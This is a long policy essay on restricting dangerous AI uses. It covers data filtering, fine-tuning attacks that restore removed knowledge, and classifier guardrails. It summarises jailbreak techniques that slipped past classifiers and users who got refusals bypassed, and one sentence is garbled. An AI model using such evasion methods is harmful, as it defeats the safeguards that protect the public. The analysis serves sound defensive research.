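# Restricting dangerous AI while progress continues: guardrails, staged deployment and enforcement between rivals

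## What it means to restrict a technology selectively

A selective restriction blocks specified dangerous uses, capabilities or research directions of a technology and leaves the rest of it free. In artificial intelligence, such a rule might stop a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen but let the company keep selling the same system to programmers, translators and drug researchers. This approach is appealing because few users have anything to do with the hazards that worry governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in daily life.

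Selective restriction is older than AI. A 1995 United Nations protocol, in force since 1998, forbids its parties to use laser weapons designed to blind people. The use of lasers for surgery, printing and range-finding continued. Anders Sandberg, in the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, counts the protocol among the more successful attempts to control a technology, since most states support it and few seem to want the weapon. But a narrow rule can leave room for designs just outside it. Sandberg adds that armies have since developed lasers that dazzle, which may partly circumvent the protocol.

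### Bans, slowdowns and liability

A general ban forbids a technology altogether, including its harmless uses. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. A general slowdown delays the whole technology without forbidding any of it, so cures arrive later as well as weapons. In AI, a deliberate slowdown at the frontier is usually called pacing. Liability after the fact lets people do as they like but makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which is supposed to make them careful. This suits harms that a court can trace and a company can afford, but it works poorly for a pandemic because no defendant could compensate the victims.

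Real policies blur these distinctions, and some restrict the money an activity depends on instead of the activity itself. In 2006 the US Congress left the legal status of online gambling unchanged but stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined gamblers found ways round the act, but in Sandberg's judgement it prevented the growth of a market aimed at Americans. Congress had less success with embryo research. In 1996 it barred federal money for work that creates or destroys human embryos, but private funders continued, and several states provided their own money to keep researchers from moving abroad. Embryo researchers could find other funders, while the gambling sites had no good substitute for the banks.

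### Differential technology development

The theory behind selective restriction in AI goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few violations do little damage, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere might be fatal. He argued that people can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons agents for as long as possible.

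Delaying a technology can be useful even if all important capabilities will eventually arrive so long as research continues, because it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. A vaccine, for example, is far more useful if it exists five years before an engineered virus than five years after. Bostrom discussed whether delay achieves anything in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in passages collected in *Differential technological development*, an introductory summary of the idea.

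In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a tool for research funders and regulators. They asked decision-makers to consider a whole portfolio of technologies and how each one changes the risk from the others. Their scheme has four categories, which they defined when they introduced the preprint. The examples come mostly from Sandberg, one of the five co-authors.

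- Risk-increasing technologies harm society, either insidiously or through their potential to cause a catastrophe. Fossil-fuel power stations do so insidiously.
- Safety technologies reduce the harm by modifying the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does when an operator fits it to a power station.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, though one might object that a seat belt is part of the car; a vaccine against an engineered virus is a cleaner case.
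- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does.

Selective restriction is the delaying half of this programme. Sandberg thinks the other half deserves more attention, and he has a neat argument for it. Take a harmful project that any one of many laboratories could carry out alone. Even if all of them mean well, each may misjudge the danger. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for *n* laboratories: about 40 per cent for ten, and 92 per cent for fifty. Restraint needs everyone. With a protective technology the arithmetic turns round, since one willing funder is enough, however many others wrongly decline. (Whether defence could replace restriction altogether is a separate dispute.)

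The scheme depends on sorting technologies correctly, and the physicist Michael Nielsen is sceptical about that. His *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) points out that well-informed people disagree about what counts as defensive, and that each side tends to find its own answer obvious. A missile shield, for example, can also aid attack, because a country behind one can strike first with less fear of retaliation. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human, among the technologies worth hastening, because it might help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a door lock is worth fitting even though it will not stop a determined burglar.

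Nielsen's first point seems to me-too-broad categories what a vague statute is to a court.

A category that people cannot apply consistently is of little use to a funder, just as a vague statute is of little use to a court. Sandbrink and colleagues concede part of this. Their approach requires that someone can foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing, and they claim only that both are sometimes possible. A later abstract calls the approach one lens among several, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name.

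### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, also traced the problem to a lack of foresight. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". By then companies have invested in the technology, users rely on it, and both will resist change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

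Predictions about how research will be used can be badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg still thinks prediction is feasible in some conditions. It helps if the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with research that makes pathogens more transmissible, or if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

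*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but far from absolute. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Regulators could know what exhaust fumes do to lungs without understanding every innovation in engine design. They let millions of dirty cars onto the roads first, but they did catch up. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse, yet the article counts both as successes because a few competent organisations run them and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The hard cases include new mechanisms of harm, and capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined.

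General-purpose AI looks very much like that last group, though a single hazard within it may not. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the model is new but the harm is an infection, which epidemiologists understand. Regulators can write selective rules for dangers that are already well understood, which is probably the best reason to prefer them to general rules while so much about AI is uncertain. But selective rules do little about unfamiliar dangers, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control.

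Collingridge advised people who expect to be wrong to keep several technical options open, favour decisions they can correct, and limit how entrenched any one technology becomes. Sandbrink and colleagues add that changing the order in which technologies develop can help even at a late stage. Solar power arrived long after coal had become entrenched, but the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, and at some point solar becomes competitive without anyone having to ban coal.

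### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. During training, the model produces an output, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats across billions or trillions of examples. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

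To train a model, developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training on that data gives the model its broad knowledge. This stage uses the most processing power, which the industry calls compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers show it chosen examples, reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. They use the same methods to teach it to decline certain requests.

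Running the trained model, which is called inference, also requires compute. It requires increasingly more because many recent models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Much of the recent gain in ability has come from this extra computation and from post-training. A rule based only on the size of the original training run will therefore miss some of what makes a model dangerous.

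A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download. If it keeps them, users send requests through a website or programming interface, and the servers return answers. The developer can filter both requests and answers, close accounts or withdraw the model. Models with published weights, called open-weight models, benefit researchers and businesses, especially those with little money. But publishing is the hardest of a developer's decisions to correct, in Collingridge's sense, because the developer cannot recall the weights. Users can also strip out the safeguards more easily and use the model without anyone knowing what they do with it.

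### Six points where a restriction can act

Rules can target at least six stages between making chips and an actual injury: the chips, the training, possession of the weights, access to the model, the individual use and the last physical step. One way to compare these stages is to ask how a rule at each would affect a person without laboratory experience who wants to make a pathogen and hopes an AI model will supply the missing expertise. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help such a person.

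According to Sandberg's survey of past bans, they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when the technology is light and easy to spread, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many parties are involved.

Chips do well on the first criterion. Nielsen notes that ASML has a de facto monopoly on the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips, and the United States has pressed the company to restrict sales to China. But a chip rule can only limit who gets computing power and how much, because the same processor can serve a vaccine project or a weapons project. In the pathogen case, a chip rule might prevent a hostile group from training its own powerful model, but it would not stop a novice from using someone else's.

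Developers can build restrictions into a model's training by removing texts with dangerous knowledge before pre-training, so that the model never learns the relevant methods, and by later training it to refuse dangerous requests. This is difficult because vaccine researchers need some of the same biology that weapon-makers want, a problem known as dual use. A developer that removes useful knowledge may also lose customers to one that does not.

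A developer can limit who holds a copy of the weights by guarding them against theft and declining to publish them. By Sandberg's criteria, weights are hard to control once they have leaked, because they are a file and easy to copy. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because code crosses borders so easily. If our novice obtains the weights of a capable model, or finds a version from which someone else has removed the refusals, the developer can no longer control how the model is used.

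While a model's weights remain on a server, its developer can give different people different levels of access. The developer might open the model's full biological abilities to a vaccine laboratory whose identity and purpose it has checked, and give everyone else a more limited version. The novice would then have to deceive the developer or borrow a researcher's account. Selective restriction is most natural here, partly because the server is the single point of enforcement that Sandberg looks for.

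Rules on individual use are even more selective. A filter can allow a question about how vaccines work and block a request for help making a dangerous virus, even when both come from the same account. Filters sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller, innocent-looking steps.

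The last point lies outside AI, because a novice who has advice must still obtain materials and do the laboratory work. One way to get materials is to order DNA from companies that make it, and those companies can screen the orders. Sandberg argues that screening needs to go beyond comparing orders with lists of known pathogens, and that benchtop DNA-making machines will need safeguards of their own. A check at this stage is especially valuable because it works the same whether the instructions came from a guarded model, an open-weight one or a textbook. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain how much protection these physical difficulties still give.

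Each of these barriers lets some attempts through, so it is sensible to use several. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies this approach to catastrophic risks in general. But the barriers are not independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that access rules, use filters and DNA screening each stop 80 per cent of the attempts that reach them. Then 8 attempts in 1,000 get through all three. If the model's weights are published, the access rules and filters no longer apply, and screening alone lets through 200 in 1,000, twenty-five times as many. Even the figure of 8 is probably too low, because a person clever enough to get past the filters is more likely than most to get past the screening too.

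## Whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from useful ones

The dual-use problem, in which one ability serves both beneficial and harmful ends, extends beyond biology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can use knowledge of cybersecurity to defend computer systems or to attack them. A developer that cannot tell its users apart must either release such an ability and accept some misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits.

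Selective restriction only makes sense if there is usually a way between these. The argument for it has three premises:

- People can identify the dangerous capabilities well enough to write a rule about them.
- Developers can withhold those capabilities without losing most of the benefits of AI.
- Nobody can easily restore what a developer has withheld.

A narrow rule removes most of the danger, and a general slowdown would be wasteful, if people can identify the dangerous capabilities, withhold them without losing many useful ones, and prevent outsiders from easily restoring them. If people cannot identify the dangerous capabilities, the rule will miss some of them or grow until it covers nearly everything. If withholding them also removes too many useful capabilities, the rule amounts to a general ban. If outsiders can easily restore them, the rule only delays the danger, though the delay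 may be worthwhile. These premises hold for some capabilities and fail for others, so it makes little sense to accept or reject them for all capabilities at once.

### Forethought's proposal

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note from the research organisation Forethought, contains a fairly concrete rule of this kind. Its author calls it closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. Most proposals for an international AI project would give the project control of all frontier development, often defined as all training above some compute threshold. The note objects that this would stop the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous ones.

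Under the alternative, the project would have a monopoly only on training runs that meet two conditions at once. The run must exceed the compute threshold. It must also aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train a very large model for some other purpose, and a small one for any purpose. Forethought singles out AI research because it expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate the work, leaving little time to keep control of the results. (Rules on automated AI research have difficulties of their own, which a later section takes up.)

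The note offers two ways to put this into law. In the first, a company needs permission for any run above the threshold, and gets it if it is trustworthy, accepts oversight and agrees not to try to improve the automation of AI research. In the second, companies don't need permission, but it is illegal to make a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought calls the permission scheme more restrictive and the prohibition riskier. The permission scheme also depends partly on what a developer is trying to do, while the prohibition depends on what the finished system can do.

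Forethought thinks enforcement looks feasible because such large training runs are so expensive that only a handful of companies could attempt them. Inspectors could audit a model's capabilities at intervals during training, or work inside the company. A company that cheated would risk exposure by whistleblowers, the loss of its right to train models and even prison for its staff, even though it could make large profits from permitted AI. Forethought therefore argues that the rule could work without an exact list of prohibited capabilities, just as financial fraud is illegal even though no statute can specify every condition under which it occurs.

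The comparison with fraud law is a good one, but only part of it carries over. Honest traders seldom defraud anyone by accident, so a person who wants to stay within the law generally can. A company that trains a better programming assistant may well get a better AI researcher without meaning to. Courts also deal with most frauds afterwards, and a society can survive a fair number of them. It might not survive many undetected training runs if Forethought is right about how fast automated research would go. Audits during training would help, provided the auditors know what to measure. One reader commenting on the note asked how anyone would draw a bright line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research on its own. A new rule on AI research would have no clear cases to start from, unlike fraud law, which has centuries of them.

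Forethought concedes that the rule may miss some sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that third parties may be able to turn an allowed model into a prohibited one, for instance by training it further. These problems may prove too difficult to solve. The note still accepts slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities in return for helpful ones, which the proposal would also reward, because some of the helpful ones would reduce other risks. Companies and countries outside the project would also have less reason to race against it if they could use most of what AI offers.

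The compute threshold also leaves a gap for protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They are smaller than frontier systems, so a threshold that only a handful of companies can reach would almost certainly exempt them, whatever their purpose. Their developers typically publish the weights, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) warns that misuse of such models could help someone design new hazardous pathogens. The threshold is therefore better suited to restricting the automation of AI research than the design of pathogens.

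Nielsen's doubts about sorting technologies apply here too, but he thinks it is often reasonably clear whether a current technology raises or lowers risk. Flame-retardant building materials are his easy case. The long-run effects of new technologies are harder to judge. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a remedy for global warming, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that individuals could use on their own. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Nielsen is drawn to a just-in-time approach, which would deal only with problems that are imminent or well understood, and he wants independent evaluators to revisit each classification regularly. For AI, that seems to favour a short list of restricted capabilities that regulators expect to revise.

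### Removing knowledge from the training data

Much of the evidence on whether developers can withhold a capability with little sacrifice comes from experiments in filtering training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology, then searched their training texts for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained too few of the terms to be flagged and were kept. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored those it judged harmless.

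The researchers then trained several models from scratch, with and without the filters. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total computation. The strict filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in the final phase.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on this test, so they dropped many of the questions that other models could answer by elimination. In a harder format that did not show the alternatives side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss of ability from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense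 and reading comprehension.

That result is encouraging, but unrelated subjects are an easy test. Any serious loss is likely to be in neighbouring subjects, where filters are imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. At those rates, a filter would catch 980 of 1,000 hazardous documents and also remove about 1,250 harmless ones. Better classifiers would make fewer errors, and O'Brien and colleagues consider building them a tractable engineering problem. That may not help, however, when a single paper contains both useful and harmful material.

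In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing weapons knowledge while keeping the science around it. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens, which can remove a medical phrase and leave the rest of a useful page for the model to learn from. Their classifier had to read the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical term in one sentence and a computer security term in another.

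Deleting tokens worked much better than deleting whole documents. It made the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, so poor at medical text that a developer using unfiltered data could have matched it with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document deletion, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, with no measurable loss in other sciences.

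Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues found this trend in models of up to 5 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in models of up to 3 billion. Extra size improves an unfiltered model's performance in the hazardous subject more than a filtered model's, so the gap between them widens. But frontier models are much bigger, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

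Removing virology from a model can reduce its average usefulness only slightly and still make it far less useful to a virologist. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to give trusted users the full ability and everyone else a reduced one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a library of dual-use texts only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train the missing material back into a private version of the model, which would cost far less than training a new one from scratch.

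Roland and colleagues built a single model with small, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, a virology text always changes the virology module but changes the model's shared core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. A developer could then switch that module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public. One training run closely approximated five separately filtered models, at a fifth of the training cost. Shilov and colleagues used a similar method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The method worked better than filtering when some texts were mislabelled. It needed about 6 per cent more compute to reach the same general ability.

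*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a riskier approach, in which a model keeps its hazardous knowledge but is trained to refuse unless a special marker is present, which only the developer's server can write. The paper acknowledges the danger if someone bypasses this safeguard. Publishing the weights would presumably defeat it, since anyone running the model could insert the marker.

All these methods work on any subject the developer chooses. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI safety techniques could serve censors, points out that data filtering can selectively suppress any information someone considers unwanted. A government that filtered or manipulated public data could also influence other developers' models without their knowledge. This risk makes it important who draws up the list of forbidden subjects and who can inspect it, but it doesn't justify leaving pathogen research in every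 training set.

### Putting a capability back

The two obvious ways to restore a model's missing knowledge are to train the model on it and to give the model the relevant text to read.

Filtering training data resists retraining better than the usual alternatives, which teach a finished model to refuse requests or suppress what it has already learned. An attacker with the weights can undo most of those measures by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of texts. A few hundred steps are usually enough. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on threat-related biology and found substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had achieved. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon undid the strongest alternative method but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of threat-related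 biology.

In absolute terms the barrier is low, as O'Brien and colleagues themselves say. The attacker's 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06 per cent of the text used in the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing time if the attacker already had suitable texts. But the texts may cost much more than the computing. The biology documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and a hazardous collection would probably be harder to assemble because experts would have to choose the contents. Filtering might therefore stop an amateur who can rent a computer but does not know which texts to train on, though it would do little to stop a state weapons laboratory.

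Removing dangerous data from training gives much less protection if that data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models made 36 per cent of that improvement on viral proteins and 99 per cent on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which anyone can download. This restored average performance on viral proteins for under $80, even at the largest size.

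Maiwald and colleagues restored some of the ability by fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 per cent of the original gap. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed much better, so the filter retained some effect. Even so, this is close to the second weakness that Forethought admits, and here the modification used only permitted data.

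The filter's effect was also uneven across viral families. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about mutations in the influenza family barely changed. A regulator who saw only the average might think the filter had made the model safe with influenza. However, models trained without certain viral families mostly failed to learn the missing ability from other families. None of these tests measures the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet links test results to that ability for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the most dangerous data, or to the models themselves, may be necessary as well as filtering.

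Giving a model a text to read is simpler than retraining it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, stopped models from using the passage. But no defence they tested survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They add that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model offers limited extra help. This is less reassuring for a model that can read forty papers and work out how they fit together than for one that only repeats what it finds.

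The third premise is therefore much safer to rely on while the developer keeps the weights private. Once they are public, filtering the training data makes misuse harder, but how much harder depends mainly on how difficult it is to get the missing data.

### The general-research objection

Facts about a particular virus are comparatively easy to withhold from a model because they come from a small, recognisable part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but fails for broad tendencies, such as producing toxic language. Research skill is probably hard to filter too, because a model can acquire it from mathematics, computer code and scientific papers in every field, rather than from a small set of documents that developers could remove.

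*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to guarantee that American systems lack the most threatening capabilities, such as the ability to design new weapons or conduct devastating cyberattacks. But those capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to keep finding and suppressing them as their models improved.

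If they succeeded, a powerful system would still be useful for research and development, and some of the resulting technologies could be threatening even if the system itself was not. For example, a model with no information about missiles might help a company develop a lighter heat-resistant material that the air force then buys. To prevent this, a guarantee would have to cover every technology the model contributes to. Patell and Guest think such broad constraints might sacrifice too much, because they could stop AI from assisting with beneficial science. They also worry that a system that cannot do something prohibited might help build another that can. Researchers do not know how to make a restriction persist reliably from one generation to the next.

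For general research ability, then, the first two premises are in tension. A rule broad enough to stop threatening technology also stops much of science, and narrowing the rule to spare science lets the technology through. This seems to me the most serious objection to selective restriction.

The objection has less force in some settings than in others. Patell and Guest want a guarantee that would convince a hostile government, but a domestic safety rule can do a lot of good without one. In the missile example, someone still has to notice the military use, build the weapon and test it. This takes money, time and skilled people, and other laws apply. A state or a large company can manage all this, but the novice with a grudge usually cannot, so withholding specific recipes still works against him. The objection is strongest when the research produces better AI, because a company with enough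 computing power can use a new training method the same week, without building a factory.

### Three cases

Forethought gives cancer screening as an example of a generally beneficial AI capability. A specialised screening model estimates the chance of a tumour from a scan. It has no obvious dangerous ability to withhold, and turning it into a tool for designing pathogens would probably be no easier than building one from scratch. A rule that stopped such a model would be badly drafted. Separating useful capabilities from dangerous ones is harder if a hospital uses a general-purpose model to read its scans. The use is still harmless, but the same model may be able to do many other things, and any restriction on training it would also affect the hospital.

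A model's ability to find software flaws is fairly easy to identify, since an evaluator can plant flaws in a program and count how many the model finds. Withholding that ability from attackers is hard because attackers and defenders both want the model to find flaws, and differ only in whether they then exploit or repair them. A developer might refuse to let the model write a finished attack, though defenders sometimes need one to prove that a flaw is real. Removing the ability altogether would also take it away from defenders, and attackers might find a substitute sooner.

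Removal might also not work. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity knowledge that their model had learned from academic papers, and they judged the result mainly by how well the model predicted such text. A model could do badly at predicting security papers and still notice a mistake in a program, because that is part of programming. The more promising way to separate good uses from bad is to give the capability to the people who maintain important software before others get it.

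Dangerous and useful capabilities are even harder to separate in coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs over many steps with little supervision. Much of AI research is the same kind of work, including writing training code, running experiments and finding out why they failed. An agent that makes fewer errors on a bank's software will probably make fewer on a training run. Roland and colleagues isolated one rare programming language, Lisp, and left the mainstream languages in the core of the model. Their experiment is good evidence that a developer can withhold a model's knowledge of one specialised body of code, but it does not show that anyone can withhold its ability to do AI research while preserving its programming ability.

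A developer could try removing machine learning papers from the training data, but the agent could still read them when it needed them. Unlike in the pathogen case, where the developer withholds a capability from strangers, the party most likely to want this capability back is the developer itself, which has the weights, data and computing power to restore it. Technical removal offers little protection against the company that does it, so Forethought has to rely on audits and penalties.

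Its two legal schemes would also treat an honest developer of coding agents differently. Under the permission scheme, a company that aimed only to build a better programming product would keep its promise even if the product turned out to be good at AI research. Under the outright prohibition, the company could be breaking the law by building that product. Regulators could avoid both results by restricting how much AI research a company lets its agents do, while leaving it free to sell them to programmers. Regulators would then need to see what the agents were doing inside the company.

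## Guardrails on dangerous uses

When a developer cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model without losing a useful one, it can leave the ability in and try to block the dangerous uses. A guardrail is a safeguard that stops people from using a deployed model for something prohibited, or stops the model from doing it. Companies that run models on their own servers usually combine several. They train the model to refuse, check requests and answers with separate software, find out who their customers are, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and suspend or report offenders. (AI agents that overstep their task without anyone asking them to raise different problems, which belong with the conditions for releasing a model.)

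### Training a model to refuse

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can judge a request only from its text, the conversation so far and any files the user has supplied. Refusal therefore works best when users are open about what they want. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building software to spy on people inside Iran. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the user spread the work over later sessions as small tasks, most of which looked like ordinary web development. The nine-in-ten figure comes from this single case and is not a general refusal rate.

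A model also cannot independently check what users say about themselves. One user in China, who was drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon, claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Claude refused when two units linked to Iranian security agencies asked for propaganda or profiles of named people, but it helped with many of their requests for surveillance software.

Some users look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a field, so once one person finds it, many others can use it.

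### Classifiers

A classifier here is a second model that checks the prompts sent to the main model and the answers it produces. The classifier can cut off an answer partway through, and the developer can update it without retraining the main model. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of rules, the constitution. The rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

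Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version refused an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19, and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. It checked requests and answers separately, which attackers learned to exploit by scattering a request through harmless-looking material or having the model reply in coded language that made sense only when read with the question.

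*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's fix, which checks each answer together with the request that produced it. This was more robust but needed 50 per cent more compute, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The first stage in the final system is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The server has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system used both scores to determine whether to block the exchange.

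Anthropic tested each design by inviting outsiders to find jailbreaks that would get the model to answer eight weapons-related questions. It counted a jailbreak as a serious breach if the model answered more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Cost relative to the earlier system | Serious breaches found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
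| Earlier system, separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The new guardrail costs 3.5 per cent as much as the earlier one. If the earlier one added about a quarter to the model's running costs, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds roughly 1 per cent.

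The evidence that the final system is harder to breach is weaker. At the earlier system's breach rate, testers would have found three or four breaches on average in 198,000 attempts, but about one time in nine they would have found one or none by chance. No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All these figures come from the company that sells the model.

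In a more direct test of the share of attacks blocked, Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to extract weapons information. Used alone, the probe missed only about 1.4 per cent of the attacks. But recorded attacks are easier to stop than live ones, because a live attacker can see what failed and try something else.

Disguising a request to get it past the classifier may also make the model's answer worse. When the researchers applied two disguises of this kind to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the answers less.

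Classifiers have trouble with research that has both peaceful and military uses. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another case, customers of an unauthorised reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete application in about an hour, for work on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim they meant any harm. Its newer models restrict a wide range of biology questions as a precaution, which inconveniences virologists much more than the average refusal rate of 0.05 per cent suggests.

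### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier flags 95 per cent of harmful requests and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 will be harmful, and the classifier will flag 95 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 flag in 106 will be correct.

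If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged requests that are harmful is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Perfect detection would raise this share only to 1 in 101, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 1 in 54.

A second check helps much more, provided it makes different mistakes from the first. If it kept 95 per cent of the genuine flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 90 genuine flags and 100 false ones would remain. This is one advantage of Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier, because their errors overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

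The number of false alarms also limits what a company can reasonably do about a single flag. If it blocks an answer by mistake, a harmless user loses one answer. If it suspended every flagged account or reported each one to the police, it would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one and overwhelm investigators with useless reports. The company needs to know more about the customer before it does either.

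### Customers and accounts

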